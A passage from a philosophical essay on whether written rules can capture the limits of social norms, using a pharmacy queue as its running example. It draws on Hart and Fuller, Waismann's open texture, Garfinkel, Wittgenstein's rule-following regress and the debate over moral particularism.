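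A norm that sounds fair can also work unfairly. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) lists doing one's share of administrative work among the behaviors that people consider appropriate and that help others. It also cites research by Linda Babcock and colleagues, who found that women volunteer for unrewarding tasks more often than men, are asked to do them more often, and agree more often. The norm of helping out may be worth having, but who does the helping depends on the expectations around it.

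Other norms seem to serve nobody. In the 1990s the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller studied heavy drinking among American students. Many students were uneasy about it but believed their classmates approved, so they kept quiet and joined in, which gave their classmates the same false impression. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A shared mistake about what other people think is enough to sustain such a norm, without any underlying value. A student who tried to work out the norm's limits from its purpose might not find a purpose.

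### Learning norms from approval and disapproval

Perhaps people can learn norms and their limits without any shared values. Leibo and colleagues have a theory of how this might work. They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce mainly because of precedent. For example, a man who remembered everyone saying "duck duck duck" instead of "hello" would greet people that way too. They define a sanction as any expression of approval or disapproval, including gossip about someone who isn't there. A norm exists when strangers across a society conventionally approve of a certain behaviour in a certain context, or disapprove of the alternative.

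On this account, people remember approval and disapproval along with the situations where they encountered them, so they can learn exceptions the same way they learn norms. Someone who has seen a crowd make way for a paramedic doesn't need to think about fairness to know that a paramedic doesn't have to queue.

The theory also explains why people are sometimes sure an act is wrong but can't say why. In research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, people who condemned eating one's dead pet dog tried out reasons, then dropped them when reminded that those reasons didn't fit the story. They couldn't find one that did, but they still condemned the act. Leibo and colleagues think such people are following a norm they learned without ever putting it into words.

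Leibo and colleagues think the members of a society disagree deeply about values and manage to live together because norms and institutions settle their conflicts. If this is right, looking for the value behind a norm may mean looking for something its followers don't share.

New cases are harder for this theory. The customer who sends her prescription from the bus resembles someone standing in the pharmacy, because she has asked for service, but also someone who is still on her way. People can't apply precedent until they decide which resemblance matters. If they agree about the case, they may be thinking about what the queue is for, or they may have learned from many other cases which resemblances usually matter. These two explanations could be very hard to tell apart, because a person who had learned exactly which resemblances bear on fairness would behave much like a person who understood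 fairness.

The theory also leaves room for more general purposes. Leibo and colleagues describe norms as a technology cultures have evolved for resolving conflicts. But resolving conflicts is a benefit of having some shared norms, and many different sets of norms could provide it. Like the benefit of silly rules, it gives little guidance about the limits of any one norm.

### Finding a purpose in an existing practice

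The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's way of attributing purposes avoids many of these difficulties. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he argues that interpreting a practice means finding the purpose that shows it in its best light, while still fitting it well enough that the interpreter has not invented a different practice. He imagines a community whose rules of courtesy require people to take off their hats to the nobility. At first they simply follow the rules. Later they come to think that courtesy has a point, such as showing respect, and that what courtesy requires depends on that point. They might then conclude that a nobleman who has behaved disgracefully is no longer owed the gesture.

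On Dworkin's approach, fairness can be the purpose of queuing if it fits what people do in queues and gives them a good reason to continue. This holds even if nobody invented queues in order to be fair, or if people keep queuing only because others glare at them when they don't. Elster's warning is no objection, because Dworkin is making a claim about what justifies queuing, not about what causes it.

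But a purpose that a philosopher finds in a norm explains how ordinary people know the norm's limits only if they look for a purpose too. Otherwise, it shows where the norm ought to stop, which may not be where anyone expects it to. In the maize example, the best justification for the norm is health, but the cooks don't use that justification.

People might look for a purpose only when they need one. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that rules can be stored results of reasoning about what everyone could agree to. A driver normally obeys a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles. If the emergency is over and the sign is still there, he can go back to the reasoning behind it and see that it may no longer apply. Queues could work the same way, since most people can think of reasons for them if pressed. Such reasoning would not help a cook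 deciding whether to leave out the ash, because she can't work out a fact about niacin by thinking about what people would agree to.

Arbitrary conventions can have purposes too. Driving on the left helps drivers coordinate, so a driver should cross to the right when roadworks send everyone that way. The need to coordinate justifies this exception, even though it could not have determined which side to choose. Similarly, the choice of black for funerals is arbitrary, but wearing it shows respect for the dead and their families. A visitor has to learn what black means there, but she can then work out that she should wear yellow if the family asks everyone to come in bright colours.

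Silly rules may also have purposes in this sense. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule silly if it has no direct material benefit, but they stress that it is not silly to the people who follow it. The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors. An Awá man who understands that association may be able to decide whether the ban covers the reddish-brown feather, while an outsider who sees the ban only as a way to practise enforcement cannot.

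Dworkin's method helps less with norms of domination. The purpose that best fits the exception for nurses does not justify the Separate Car Act, and an interpreter may have to conclude that nothing does. If so, such norms can still have limits, but those limits don't come from any value worth serving.

The purpose argument works best for norms whose followers see roughly the same point and can use it to decide new cases. Queuing, giving up a seat on the bus, not swearing in front of children and much of good manners are probably like this. For driving on the left and mourning dress, purposes explain some of the exceptions but not the content. The limits people actually observe come from tradition in the case of adding ash to maize, and from students' mistaken beliefs about one another in the case of heavy student drinking.

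A single norm can rest partly on a purpose and partly on custom. Fairness may explain why a man in a queue should not hold places for twenty neighbours, but whether he may hold one for his wife while she parks the car could depend on what people in his town have always put up with.

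## Why do written rules miss what they are for?

A written rule can work against the purpose of the norm it describes, even when that purpose is clear, as it is with queuing. This happens for at least three reasons. The rule's general wording has to cover cases its writer didn't foresee. The people who use the rule make allowances that nobody wrote down. And the wording alone can't determine how the rule applies, because someone has to understand it first. Better drafting helps with some of these problems more than others.

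### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the *Harvard Law Review* published an exchange between two legal philosophers, H. L. A. Hart of Oxford and Lon Fuller of Harvard. They disagreed about whether the wicked statutes of Nazi Germany had been law, but they also argued about a much smaller matter, a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. (Experimenters have since tried versions of this rule on ordinary people.)

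A rule against vehicles in a public park plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, argued that people could not communicate unless general words had some standard instances that nobody doubted. These make up a word's core of settled meaning. Around the core is a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instances but lack others, and new inventions keep adding to it.

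A judge can't decide a case in the penumbra by deduction. Logic shows only that if a toy car is a vehicle, the rule forbids it. Hart imagined a judge who avoids the choice by defining "vehicle" by three features of an ordinary car: it normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. This judge would have to keep out a child's electric car and let in bicycles, whatever the effect on the park. A sensible judge would think about what the rule is for, but Hart denied that she would be finding something already in the rule. He preferred to say that laws are "incurably incomplete" and that judges complete them. In the core, he thought, the words are the law, because otherwise rules could not control what courts decide.

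Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, attacked Hart's idea of a core. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it would be an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. Fuller asks whether the truck belongs to the core or the penumbra, and both answers are awkward for Hart. If it belongs to the core, a judge must forbid the memorial without considering why the rule exists. If it belongs to the penumbra, the reason can only be the rule's purpose, since a working truck is an ordinary vehicle.

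In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Schauer stresses that the truck is a problem where the rule's wording seemed clear. The pharmacy's rule has this problem as well as the problem of unclear wording. When a customer sends her prescription from the bus, the staff don't know whether she has "arrived", just as Hart's judge doesn't know whether a toy car is a vehicle. When the fourth customer in line collapses, everyone knows who arrived first, but the rule still gives the wrong result.

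Fuller's other example is a statute that fines anyone five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. An officer arrests two men. One is a passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. The other has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger has slept, but Fuller suggests that a judge could release him and fine the other man without being unfaithful to the law, because the statute's obvious target is someone who sprawls across a bench while tired travellers stand.

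A legislator could have written a better statute. Fuller suggests that "sleep" could mean something like stretching out in the station for the night, or appearing to intend to. That definition gives the right result for both men, but it also covers a family that lies down on the floor because a storm has cancelled every train until morning, and few people would want to fine them.

The two halves of the example are not equally convincing. Releasing a man who has technically broken the law does him no harm. But the man with the blanket could say that he read the statute, stayed awake and did nothing it mentions. Hart observes that some judges think it fairer to give the words of a criminal statute the meaning that would occur to an ordinary person, even if this defeats other values. (Schauer also thinks judges sometimes have good reason to keep to the words.)

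Fuller goes further and doubts that anyone can ever interpret a word in a statute without knowing the statute's aim. His example is the incomplete sentence "All improvements must be promptly reported to ...". "Improvements" means improvements in patients' health if the sentence ends with "the head nurse", but improvements in land and buildings if it ends with "the Town Planning Authority". On this view, even an ordinary car is an easy case only because readers can see that it must stay out whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or to keep people safe.

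This seems too strong. The fragment shows that readers need to know what a rule is about, which they often work out by guessing its purpose. But people also apply rules whose purposes they don't know. The cooks who add ash to their maize can easily tell ash from flour. Fuller might reply that they know the ash is for cooking dinner, but they can know this without knowing that the norm prevents pellagra.

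The truck example doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because it needs only one clear word that leads to a bad result. In the preface to his *Essays in Jurisprudence and Philosophy* (1983), Hart later conceded that whether a rule applies to a case is a different question from whether the conventions of language settle it, and that an obvious purpose can show that a word has an unusual meaning in a particular rule.

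None of this shows that such cases are common. Hart complained that American lawyers were preoccupied with the penumbra of borderline cases. Schauer notes that one of them, Karl Llewellyn, had admitted that the disputes reaching the courts were a skewed sample, bearing the same relation to the rest "as does homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, to our normal life". Philosophers' examples, such as the war memorial in the park, are even less typical, because philosophers choose them to be difficult.

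### Cases that nobody imagined

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to think that no definition of "vehicle" would be careful enough for a council to avoid trouble. In his paper *Verifiability* (1945), he imagines an animal that looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. People could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. The way they have used the word "cat" so far doesn't settle which, because they have never needed to decide.

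Waismann called this feature of words *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. The philosopher William Kneale suggested the English term "open texture", according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). Waismann was arguing against the theory that a statement is meaningful only if someone could conclusively verify it. According to Margalit's summary of the argument in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in every possible situation, because nobody can envisage them all.

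Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. The word "heap" is vague because people are already unsure how many grains make one, but anyone who needs an answer can choose a number. Waismann thought more accurate rules could remove vagueness but not open texture. Suppose a council defines a vehicle as any wheeled machine that weighs more than ten kilograms. This settles the status of toy cars and most bicycles. If somebody then arrived on a four-legged walking machine, the council could add legs to the definition, but it still would not have dealt with other cases it had not foreseen.

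Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, traces the idea to Waismann's friend Ludwig Wittgenstein and criticises Waismann for mixing points about meaning with points about knowledge. The difference matters when judging whether a rule is incomplete. If a park keeper doesn't know whether a machine is a vehicle because he hasn't looked at it closely, he can find out by looking. The rule itself is incomplete only if he could know everything about the machine and still have no answer.

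Arnold and Scheutz needed the premise that any finite set of riders can conflict with a norm's purpose in some circumstance. Open texture comes close to supplying it. But open texture means that a rule may give no answer in a new case, while the premise requires a wrong answer. A drafter can also close the gaps by adding that the park is open to anything outside the definition. Every case then has an answer, but the rule admits the walking machine even if it tramples the flower beds.

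With that closing clause, the definition may give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have given none. The drafter wrote the clause without knowing which machines people would invent, so it is unlikely to suit all of them. Mistakes are therefore likely but not certain. For a small park over a short period, the definition might never fail.

### What everybody leaves out

The pharmacy's rule is incomplete in a more ordinary way. The staff serve people in order of arrival, but they don't serve the postman, the toddler holding her father's hand, or the man sheltering from the rain. The rule has no exceptions for them, even though such cases are familiar and predictable. The postman, for example, comes every day. Nobody mentions these cases because everyone who uses the rule already knows what to do.

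The sociologist Harold Garfinkel described how much of this work people do in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). (Ethnomethodology is the study of the methods people use to make sense of everyday life.) He and his colleagues wanted to know how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles selected applicants for treatment. Two graduate students followed written instructions to record information from more than 1,500 of the clinic's folders on a coding sheet. Garfinkel tested this procedure in the usual way, by checking how often the students agreed with each other, but he also looked at how they reached their answers.

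He found that the coders relied on what they knew about how the clinic worked, which was what the coding was supposed to discover. They used this knowledge whenever they wanted to be sure they had recorded what really happened, even when a folder's contents were unambiguous. So agreement between two coders did not show that the instructions had produced it.

Garfinkel named several of the coders' practices. "Et cetera" means treating an instruction as also covering things similar to those it mentions. "Unless" means treating it as having exceptions that any sensible person would recognise. Coders also let doubtful items pass, and sometimes accepted as correct something a rule prohibited, because it had already happened. Suppose coders are instructed to record an interview whenever a folder contains a completed interview form. One form has a patient's name and a date, but every answer reads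 "did not attend". A coder who records that no interview took place is using an "unless" that the instructions don't contain.

Garfinkel denied that adding more definite instructions would control or remove these practices, because coders relied on the practices to recognise what the instructions referred to. If a new instruction covered patients who did not attend, coders would still have to decide, for example, whether it applied to a patient who came late and talked to the doctor for five minutes in the corridor. When researchers tried to suppress the practices while keeping the instructions clear, the coders were bewildered. Lehn (2017), in *Ethnomethodology*, concludes more generally that rules are too generic to describe in advance everything that matters in particular circumstances.

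An exercise Garfinkel set his students shows how the remedy fails. He asked them to write down an ordinary conversation on the left of a page, and on the right what the speakers had understood each other to be saying. In one, a husband remarked that his son had put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. His wife understood that the boy was four, that he and his father had been on their way home from nursery school, and that he had never before been able to reach. Garfinkel kept asking for more accuracy and clarity, and the task grew because each explanation relied on things it didn't explain. When he told the students to assume he would know only what they had literally written, they gave up and said it was impossible.

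Garfinkel's evidence has limits. He describes what a few people did but doesn't count how often they did it, and students may abandon a task that they could finish with enough time or pay. He also doesn't show that any particular allowance is impossible to write down, since the pharmacist could add the postman to her rule.

In practice, though, these allowances usually bring a rule closer to its purpose. Anyone who watches the pharmacy will see a written rule working well and may give the rule the credit. But the text was never meant to work by itself. If the owner sends only the text to a new branch whose staff have never queued for anything, they may treat the postman as a customer and ask what he would like.

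### Rules for applying rules

Wittgenstein raised a more basic difficulty in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to write the even numbers by adding 2, and tests him on numbers up to 1,000. When the pupil goes further, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008. The teacher tells him to do what he did before, and the pupil replies that he is. He may have understood "add 2" the way most people would understand "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000 and so on".

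The teacher could explain "add 2" with another rule, such as "always make the same change to the last number". But the pupil may have his own idea of what "the same change" is. The argument can be set out like this:

1. A person can apply an explicit rule correctly or incorrectly.
2. Suppose that a correct application is always correct because of a further explicit rule, which interprets the original one.
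3. A person can apply the further rule correctly or incorrectly too, so it needs another rule to interpret it.
4. This never ends, so no application of any rule would ever be correct.
5. But people do apply rules correctly.
6. So some applications are correct without a further explicit rule to make them so.

Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, and that people show this grasp in what they do. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom concluded that explicit rules presuppose norms implicit in practice. People treat each other's behaviour as right or wrong before anyone puts the standard into words. For example, a mother steers her child back into a queue long before he could understand a rule about waiting his turn.

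Brandom thought that such a norm was more than a pattern in what people do. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1,000 fits both the teacher's rule and his own, so his past behaviour alone doesn't show which rule he was following or whether he later made a mistake.

Other philosophers doubt that practice can explain what rules can't. McCullagh (2002), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Practices*, argues that if there is a regress of rules, there is also a regress of practices. Presumably one can take part in a practice correctly or incorrectly, and we can then ask what makes the difference. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, argues that Brandom doesn't escape the dilemma he sets for others, even though he describes practices in normative terms from the start. If they are right, nobody has yet explained how the regress stops, though it must stop somewhere for the teacher to be right about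 1,002.

The regress tells us less about the pharmacy than it might seem to. It applies to every rule, including "add 2", and nobody thinks that "add 2" fails to serve its purpose. So it can't explain why some rules fit their purposes worse than others. It also doesn't show that a rule must fail among people who already share a practice. If everyone in a town agrees about what counts as arriving, a notice that says "order of arrival" can rely on their agreement. (John McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's remarks in arguing that no code could state what a virtuous person knows, which is a further claim.)

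The regress does rule out a text that needs nobody's understanding. Even computer code needs it, although a machine carries out an instruction without interpreting it. If a fault makes the machine print 1,004 after 1,000, the output is a mistake only because the programmers wanted the machine to do something else.

### Do purposes do any better?

Fuller thought that judges should interpret a rule by its purpose. But a purpose put into words is another general sentence. Suppose the ban on vehicles exists "to keep the park quiet". A noisy car plainly defeats that purpose, but whether a brass band on a summer evening does is debatable. People also make allowances when they apply this sentence, since nobody thinks it requires a mother to take her crying baby home. Someone could also misunderstand "quiet", just as a pupil can misunderstand "add 2".

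A rule may also have several purposes. Fuller mentions quiet and safety, which are both reasons to keep out a noisy car. But a silent electric car driven at speed threatens only safety, and a parked ice-cream van that plays its chimes all afternoon disturbs only the quiet. The memorial truck seems to be an easy case because it makes no noise and endangers nobody. It is harder if the council also wanted to keep the park looking like a park, because the citizens who oppose the truck as an eyesore would then have a point.

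A rule's purpose is harder to apply when it is described more abstractly. The council presumably wanted quiet so that people could enjoy the park, but the truck would make the park more enjoyable for the patriots and less so for their opponents. More abstractly still, the council wanted the town to be a good place to live, which implies almost nothing definite about trucks.

Hart made a related point in *The Concept of Law* (1961), arguing that people who make rules have partly indeterminate aims because they don't know what will happen in the future. A council that bans vehicles for the sake of peace and quiet may never have thought about children in electric toy cars. When the children turn up, the council has to decide how much peace to give up for their pleasure. It had no earlier view on this for the word "vehicle" to express, so its decision makes its aim more definite.

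Fuller partly agrees. He says that reflecting on imaginary cases can clarify an end as well as the means to it, and that judges inevitably help create the structure of thought they are trying to discern in a statute. This is a problem for the idea that purposes determine a norm's limits. If people make a purpose more precise when they meet a new case, the purpose was not precise enough beforehand to settle that case.

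Judges can also go too far when they interpret a rule by its purpose. Fuller imagines a judge who reasons that a statute against selling absinthe is meant to promote health, that everyone knows absinthe is wholesome, and that the statute must therefore direct people to sell it. Fuller admits that telling this judge to use common sense would be an evasion. He answers that a statute has a structure, which comes partly from its relation to other rules, and that a judge may be creative only within that structure. He concedes that the structure has its own penumbra of unclear cases.

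His example of Sunday golf shows why the limits matter. One statute forbids golf on Sundays and another compels everyone to go to church, and both may exist to increase church attendance. An unbeliever might find the golf ban annoying but compulsory prayer an affront to his dignity. A judge who cared only about the common purpose would have no reason to limit the first statute to golf. The legislators who banned golf chose a limited means to their end, and stating only the end leaves out that choice.

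Hart adds that a decision can serve its purpose intelligently and still be wicked. A Nazi court might have chosen the sentence for a critic of the regime by working out what would best terrify the public. So a judge who finds the true purpose of a rule may not have found a reason to follow it. The exception for nurses in Louisiana's railway law also suggests this.

These difficulties weaken Fuller's case but don't defeat it. Purposes share some of the problems that words have, which Fuller doesn't quite deny, and they don't always supply an answer when the words don't. But he can show that a rule's wording gives the wrong result without stating its purpose completely, as long as every plausible purpose supports the same answer. The snoring passenger meets this condition better than the truck does. Whether the statute is meant to free the benches, keep the station orderly or stop people from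 living there, fining a man who dozed off sitting up while waiting for his train achieves nothing.

A person's purpose can cover a case she never thought of. Wittgenstein imagines being asked to show some children a game and teaching them to gamble with dice. The person who asked could truthfully say that she didn't mean that sort of game, even if dice had never crossed her mind. Her purpose rules out gambling because she cares about the children and gambling is clearly bad for them, but it might not settle whether to teach them poker for matchsticks.

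## Does moral particularism show that no list of conditions can succeed?

A list of exceptions might fail even if every word in it were clear, because morality may be too irregular for any list to capture. Moral particularists deny that sound moral judgement depends on a supply of general principles, and generalists hold that it does. If no finite set of principles covers everything people ought to do, a pharmacist who keeps adding conditions to her queuing rule may never finish.

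The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes several particularist claims. Some particularists deny that there are any moral principles, while others say only that we have no good reason to believe in them. Richard Holton thinks that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, has argued that moral judgement can do without principles whether or not there are any. Others only advise against using principles as guides.

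The pharmacist's list must fail if there are no true principles, or if no finite set of them is enough. The other claims threaten her less. People can judge well without a list even if a complete list exists, just as they can ride bicycles without knowing the physics.

### Ross and Dancy on promises

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross listed "prima facie duties", such as keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming people. *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) restates Ross's view as a theory of reasons. In this theory, the fact that an act breaks a promise always counts against it, but how much this counts varies from case to case. Ross thought that no general rules could settle which duty matters more when two conflict, so people have to use their judgement.

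This is already a problem for a rule meant to decide cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy distinguishes absolute principles, such as "breaking a promise is always wrong", from contributory ones, such as "breaking a promise always counts against an act". The pharmacy's rule tells staff whom to serve, so it works like an absolute principle. Ross could agree that arriving first always counts in a customer's favour and still deny that any list of exceptions settles when something else counts for more.

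Dancy goes further than Ross. He is a holist about reasons, meaning he thinks a feature that counts for an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. In one of his examples, something looks red to a woman, which would normally give her a reason to believe it is red. But she knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, so its looking red is now a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy doesn't see why moral reasons should work differently from reasons for belief. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, for example, but might count in its favour if someone is protesting against a law that interferes with private life.

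The moral relevance of order of arrival seems to vary in this way too. Arriving first normally gives a customer a claim to be served first, but not if he is first because he falsely told everyone else that the pharmacy was closed.

Dancy has terms for the different ways facts can matter. Suppose Ana promises her neighbour to collect his prescription before the pharmacy closes at six. Her promise is a favourer, a fact that counts in favour of going.

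The neighbour did not force her to promise, and this fact is an enabler. It does not itself count in favour of going, since millions of people have never forced Ana to promise anything and she has no reason to run errands for them. But the promise counts only if it is true. If the neighbour had threatened to poison her dog unless she promised, his threat would be a disabler, and the promise would give her no reason to go. (She might still go because she feared for the dog, but that is a different reason.)

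Other facts change how much the promise counts. An intensifier makes it count for more, as when the neighbour relied on Ana's promise and turned down his sister's offer to go. An attenuator makes it count for less, as when he rings to say that tomorrow would do almost as well.

At half past five Ana's son breaks his arm. Her promise still gives her a reason to keep it, but she has a stronger reason to go to the hospital. She should probably ring the neighbour and apologise, though she would hardly owe an apology to a man who had threatened her dog. Both the threat and the broken arm are defeaters, but the threat disables the promise by cancelling the reason it gave her, while the broken arm only outweighs that reason.

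Dancy also thinks a promise can count against doing what one promised. He imagines someone who has promised not to keep her next three promises. If Ana had made that promise to a friend on Monday, her promise to the neighbour on Tuesday might be a reason not to go to the pharmacy. This example isn't decisive, because Ross could say that Ana has two ordinary promises that conflict, and that the Tuesday promise still counts in favour of going while the Monday promise counts against it.

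Not every particularist thinks that all features vary in how they count. Garrett Cullity's *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* describes a weak form of the view, on which some features always count the same way and others don't. Berker notes that even Dancy has conceded that there may be a "privileged few" reasons that always count the same way, probably including the deliberate infliction of undeserved pain.

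### Does variation rule out principles?

Many particularists have argued from holism to the conclusion that there are no moral principles, roughly like this:

1. Any feature that counts for an act in one case can count for nothing, or against it, in another.
2. A moral principle is a claim that some feature counts the same way in every case.
3. So there are no true moral principles.

In *Principled Ethics*, Ridge and McKeever (2006) defend generalism and reject the second premise, because a principle can specify when a feature counts and when it does not. For example, the pleasure an act brings usually counts in its favour, but particularists point out that if a man tortures a cat for fun, his pleasure makes things worse. The principle "pleasure counts in favour of an act, unless it is pleasure in another's suffering" fits both cases. The significance of pleasure varies, as holism requires,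 but one clause describes the variation.

Immanuel Kant, who defended moral principles, seems to have held a similar view about happiness. On Ridge and McKeever's reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the act is consistent with the moral law, and has no weight otherwise.

When a staircase light has one switch upstairs and another downstairs, pressing the upstairs switch turns the light on or off depending on the position of the other switch. The effect of the upstairs switch depends entirely on context, but an electrician can describe the whole system in a sentence. Holism implies that the effects of moral features also vary with context, but it leaves open whether that variation follows a regular pattern.

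Someone can also doubt that principles are enough without being a holist. Ross thought that each prima facie duty always counts in the same direction but that no rules determine how much it counts, so he had no general principles for deciding what to do overall.

Dancy has two answers. One is that holism would make any true principles "cosmic accidents" (*Ethics Without Principles*, 2004). If nothing about reasons requires them to behave regularly, a finite list of conditions could fit them all only by a remarkable coincidence. Ridge and McKeever reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on generalism that this depends on what goodness is. If being good simply is being a pleasure that involves no malice, the principle about the cat is no more an accident than the fact that water contains hydrogen.

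Few people accept that account of goodness, but the reply also works for smaller cases. The conditions that disable a promise seem to be related. Threats and lies both cancel promises because they prevent a person from freely deciding to bind herself. Someone who understood this could probably predict that a promise made while sleepwalking wouldn't count either. In *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* (2010), Mark Schroeder likewise sets out to explain holism with a few simple assumptions, and challenges the inference that morality defies generalisation.

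Dancy's other answer is that even a complete list of conditions would not be the reason for an action. Suppose a generalist starts with "Ana promised to go", and adds "and going is not immoral" and "and nobody forced her to promise". Dancy says that this process "has no obvious stopping point", but he allows that we may eventually run out of counter-examples. Even then, he thinks, Ana's reason for going would simply be that she promised. The list would only guarantee that the promise counts as a reason, and Dancy sees no need for such a guarantee.

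This answer is good if the question is whether a rule can explain why its verdicts are right. A rule that puts promises, threats and immoral errands in a single list does not show that they play different roles. But the answer does not help to show that a list must give wrong verdicts. The pharmacist wants her staff to serve the right person, so a list that guaranteed this would suit her.

Generalists can also accept that most features vary in moral relevance but insist that a few do not. Perhaps order of arrival matters only when it is a fair way of taking turns, while fairness itself always counts. Roger Crisp suggests that the features that do not vary are virtues such as honesty, generosity and justice. Dancy replies in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that even virtues vary. He says that wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this is no reason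 to do it.

The reply is less convincing for fairness than for considerateness, because it is hard to think of a queue in which fairness would not matter. But if fairness is the only feature whose relevance never varies, the pharmacist still has to work out what is fair in each case, so her principle would always be true but would give her staff very little help.

### Adding up the reasons

Holism alone doesn't show that a list must fail, but Berker finds that particularists also make a stronger claim that would. They hold that no finite formula determines which act is right from the directions and weights of all the reasons in a case. If this is true, Ana could know exactly how much her promise and her son's broken arm each count, and there would still be no formula for deciding what to do.

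Dancy says that reasons do not always combine by simple addition. That is plausible, but many formulas are not simple addition. Berker gives the example of a function that adds two whole numbers if both are even and multiplies them if either is odd. Examples in which addition fails therefore cannot show that there is no formula at all, which is what the particularist needs to show.

Berker also doubts that the claim is compatible with holism. He compares moral reasons to the gravitational forces on a particle. In Newton's physics, one body pulls another with the same force whatever other bodies are nearby, and the total force is the sum of the pulls. If each pull could change or reverse whenever a third body moved, and no formula connected the separate pulls to the total, it would be hard to know what it meant to say that one body was pulling another. Berker thinks that the idea of a fact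 "counting in favour" of an act loses its meaning in the same way if particularists hold that neither how reasons arise nor how they combine can be stated.

His objection doesn't prove that morality fits a finite formula. A particularist could stop talking about reasons and weights and say that morality is irregular in some other way. But she would need another argument, because the usual one begins with reasons.

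### Do moral concepts have a shape?

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argued for what he calls uncodifiability without starting from holism. He claimed that a virtuous person knows what to do on each occasion because she sees situations in a distinctive way, not because she applies universal principles. But rules could still exist even if she sees the answer without applying them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a fluent speaker can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar has rules she may never have heard of.

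McDowell gave a different argument in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). People would call it pushing in to walk to the front, join a friend near the till, or hold places for twenty neighbours. A paramedic who walks to the front is not pushing in. If we describe these acts only as movements around a shop, the acts of pushing in may share no feature that the paramedic's act lacks. Philosophers call a concept "shapeless" if the things it applies to share no feature that can be described without moral terms.

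According to McDowell, people can apply the concept to new cases because they share interests and feelings, such as a sense of what is outrageous or what deserves forgiveness. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives an example from China. A grown man puts on colourful clothes and dances in front of his aged parents, and a Chinese observer recognises this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances and notice everything they have in common without understanding why they are pious, because he doesn't understand why people there group certain acts together. Similarly, someone who didn't know why people resent queue-jumpers might memorise a hundred examples of pushing in and still misjudge the next one.

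If this is right, it supports the view that people use a norm's purpose to find its limits. But McDowell claims only that there need not be a shape that an outsider could describe. A list of conditions is certain to fail only if there is no such shape, and studying what a word means cannot settle whether there is one. People used the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone discovered that river water and well water had the same chemical composition.

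In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that the cases a moral word covers must follow a pattern. As Tsu sets out their reasoning, people learn a word such as "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. They could not do this if the examples were related only at random, so they must have picked up a pattern. The pattern may be complicated. Wittgenstein denied that all games have something in common, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith also count a list of features joined by "or" as a pattern.

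They add that moral words apply because of how things are. They say this is why people who oppose contraception as unnatural have to explain why they do not also oppose spectacles. If the acts people call wrong had nothing else in common, it would be incredible that people applied the word so consistently.

Tsu replies that if the pattern is short and clear, it is odd that nobody has stated one, even for games, and that if it is enormously complicated, Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how anybody learns it. Tsu adds that people may instead learn concepts by comparing new examples with typical ones. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one, which suggests that they make such comparisons. They could do this even if no feature belonged to every bird.

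But comparing things with typical examples is still a regular procedure. If someone decides whether an act is pushing into a queue by how closely it resembles a few standard cases, her decisions follow a pattern that depends on those cases and on what she counts as a resemblance. The pattern may just be very hard to express as a list of conditions. Similarly, most people easily recognise a friend's face but could not teach anyone else to do so from a written description.

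Tsu's other example is jade. Jewellers apply the word consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. Tsu accepts that both share the shape of being "either jadeite or nephrite", but he says a shape of this kind is too trivial for anyone to care about. That may be true in moral philosophy, where people want to know what makes wrong acts wrong, but it is not true for a customs officer who has to tax jade, because he needs only a rule with two clauses. He would have trouble only if people kept finding new minerals and calling them jade.

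Ridge and McKeever make a similar argument from practical wisdom. They think a wise person can judge a full range of new cases reliably only if a finite number of features count as reasons, and a finite number of enablers and defeaters affect them in regular ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that this exaggerates what wise people can do. Perhaps wisdom is a skill that works well in most situations and fails in utterly unfamiliar ones. If so, the existence of wise people shows only that morality is regular across the situations they can handle. That is a weaker conclusion than Ridge and McKeever want, but it may be enough for a shop.

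### Ten features and 1,024 cases

If a queue has ten yes-or-no features, a table that lists a verdict for every combination needs 1,024 lines. A rule that gives the same verdicts may be much shorter, depending on the pattern of verdicts.

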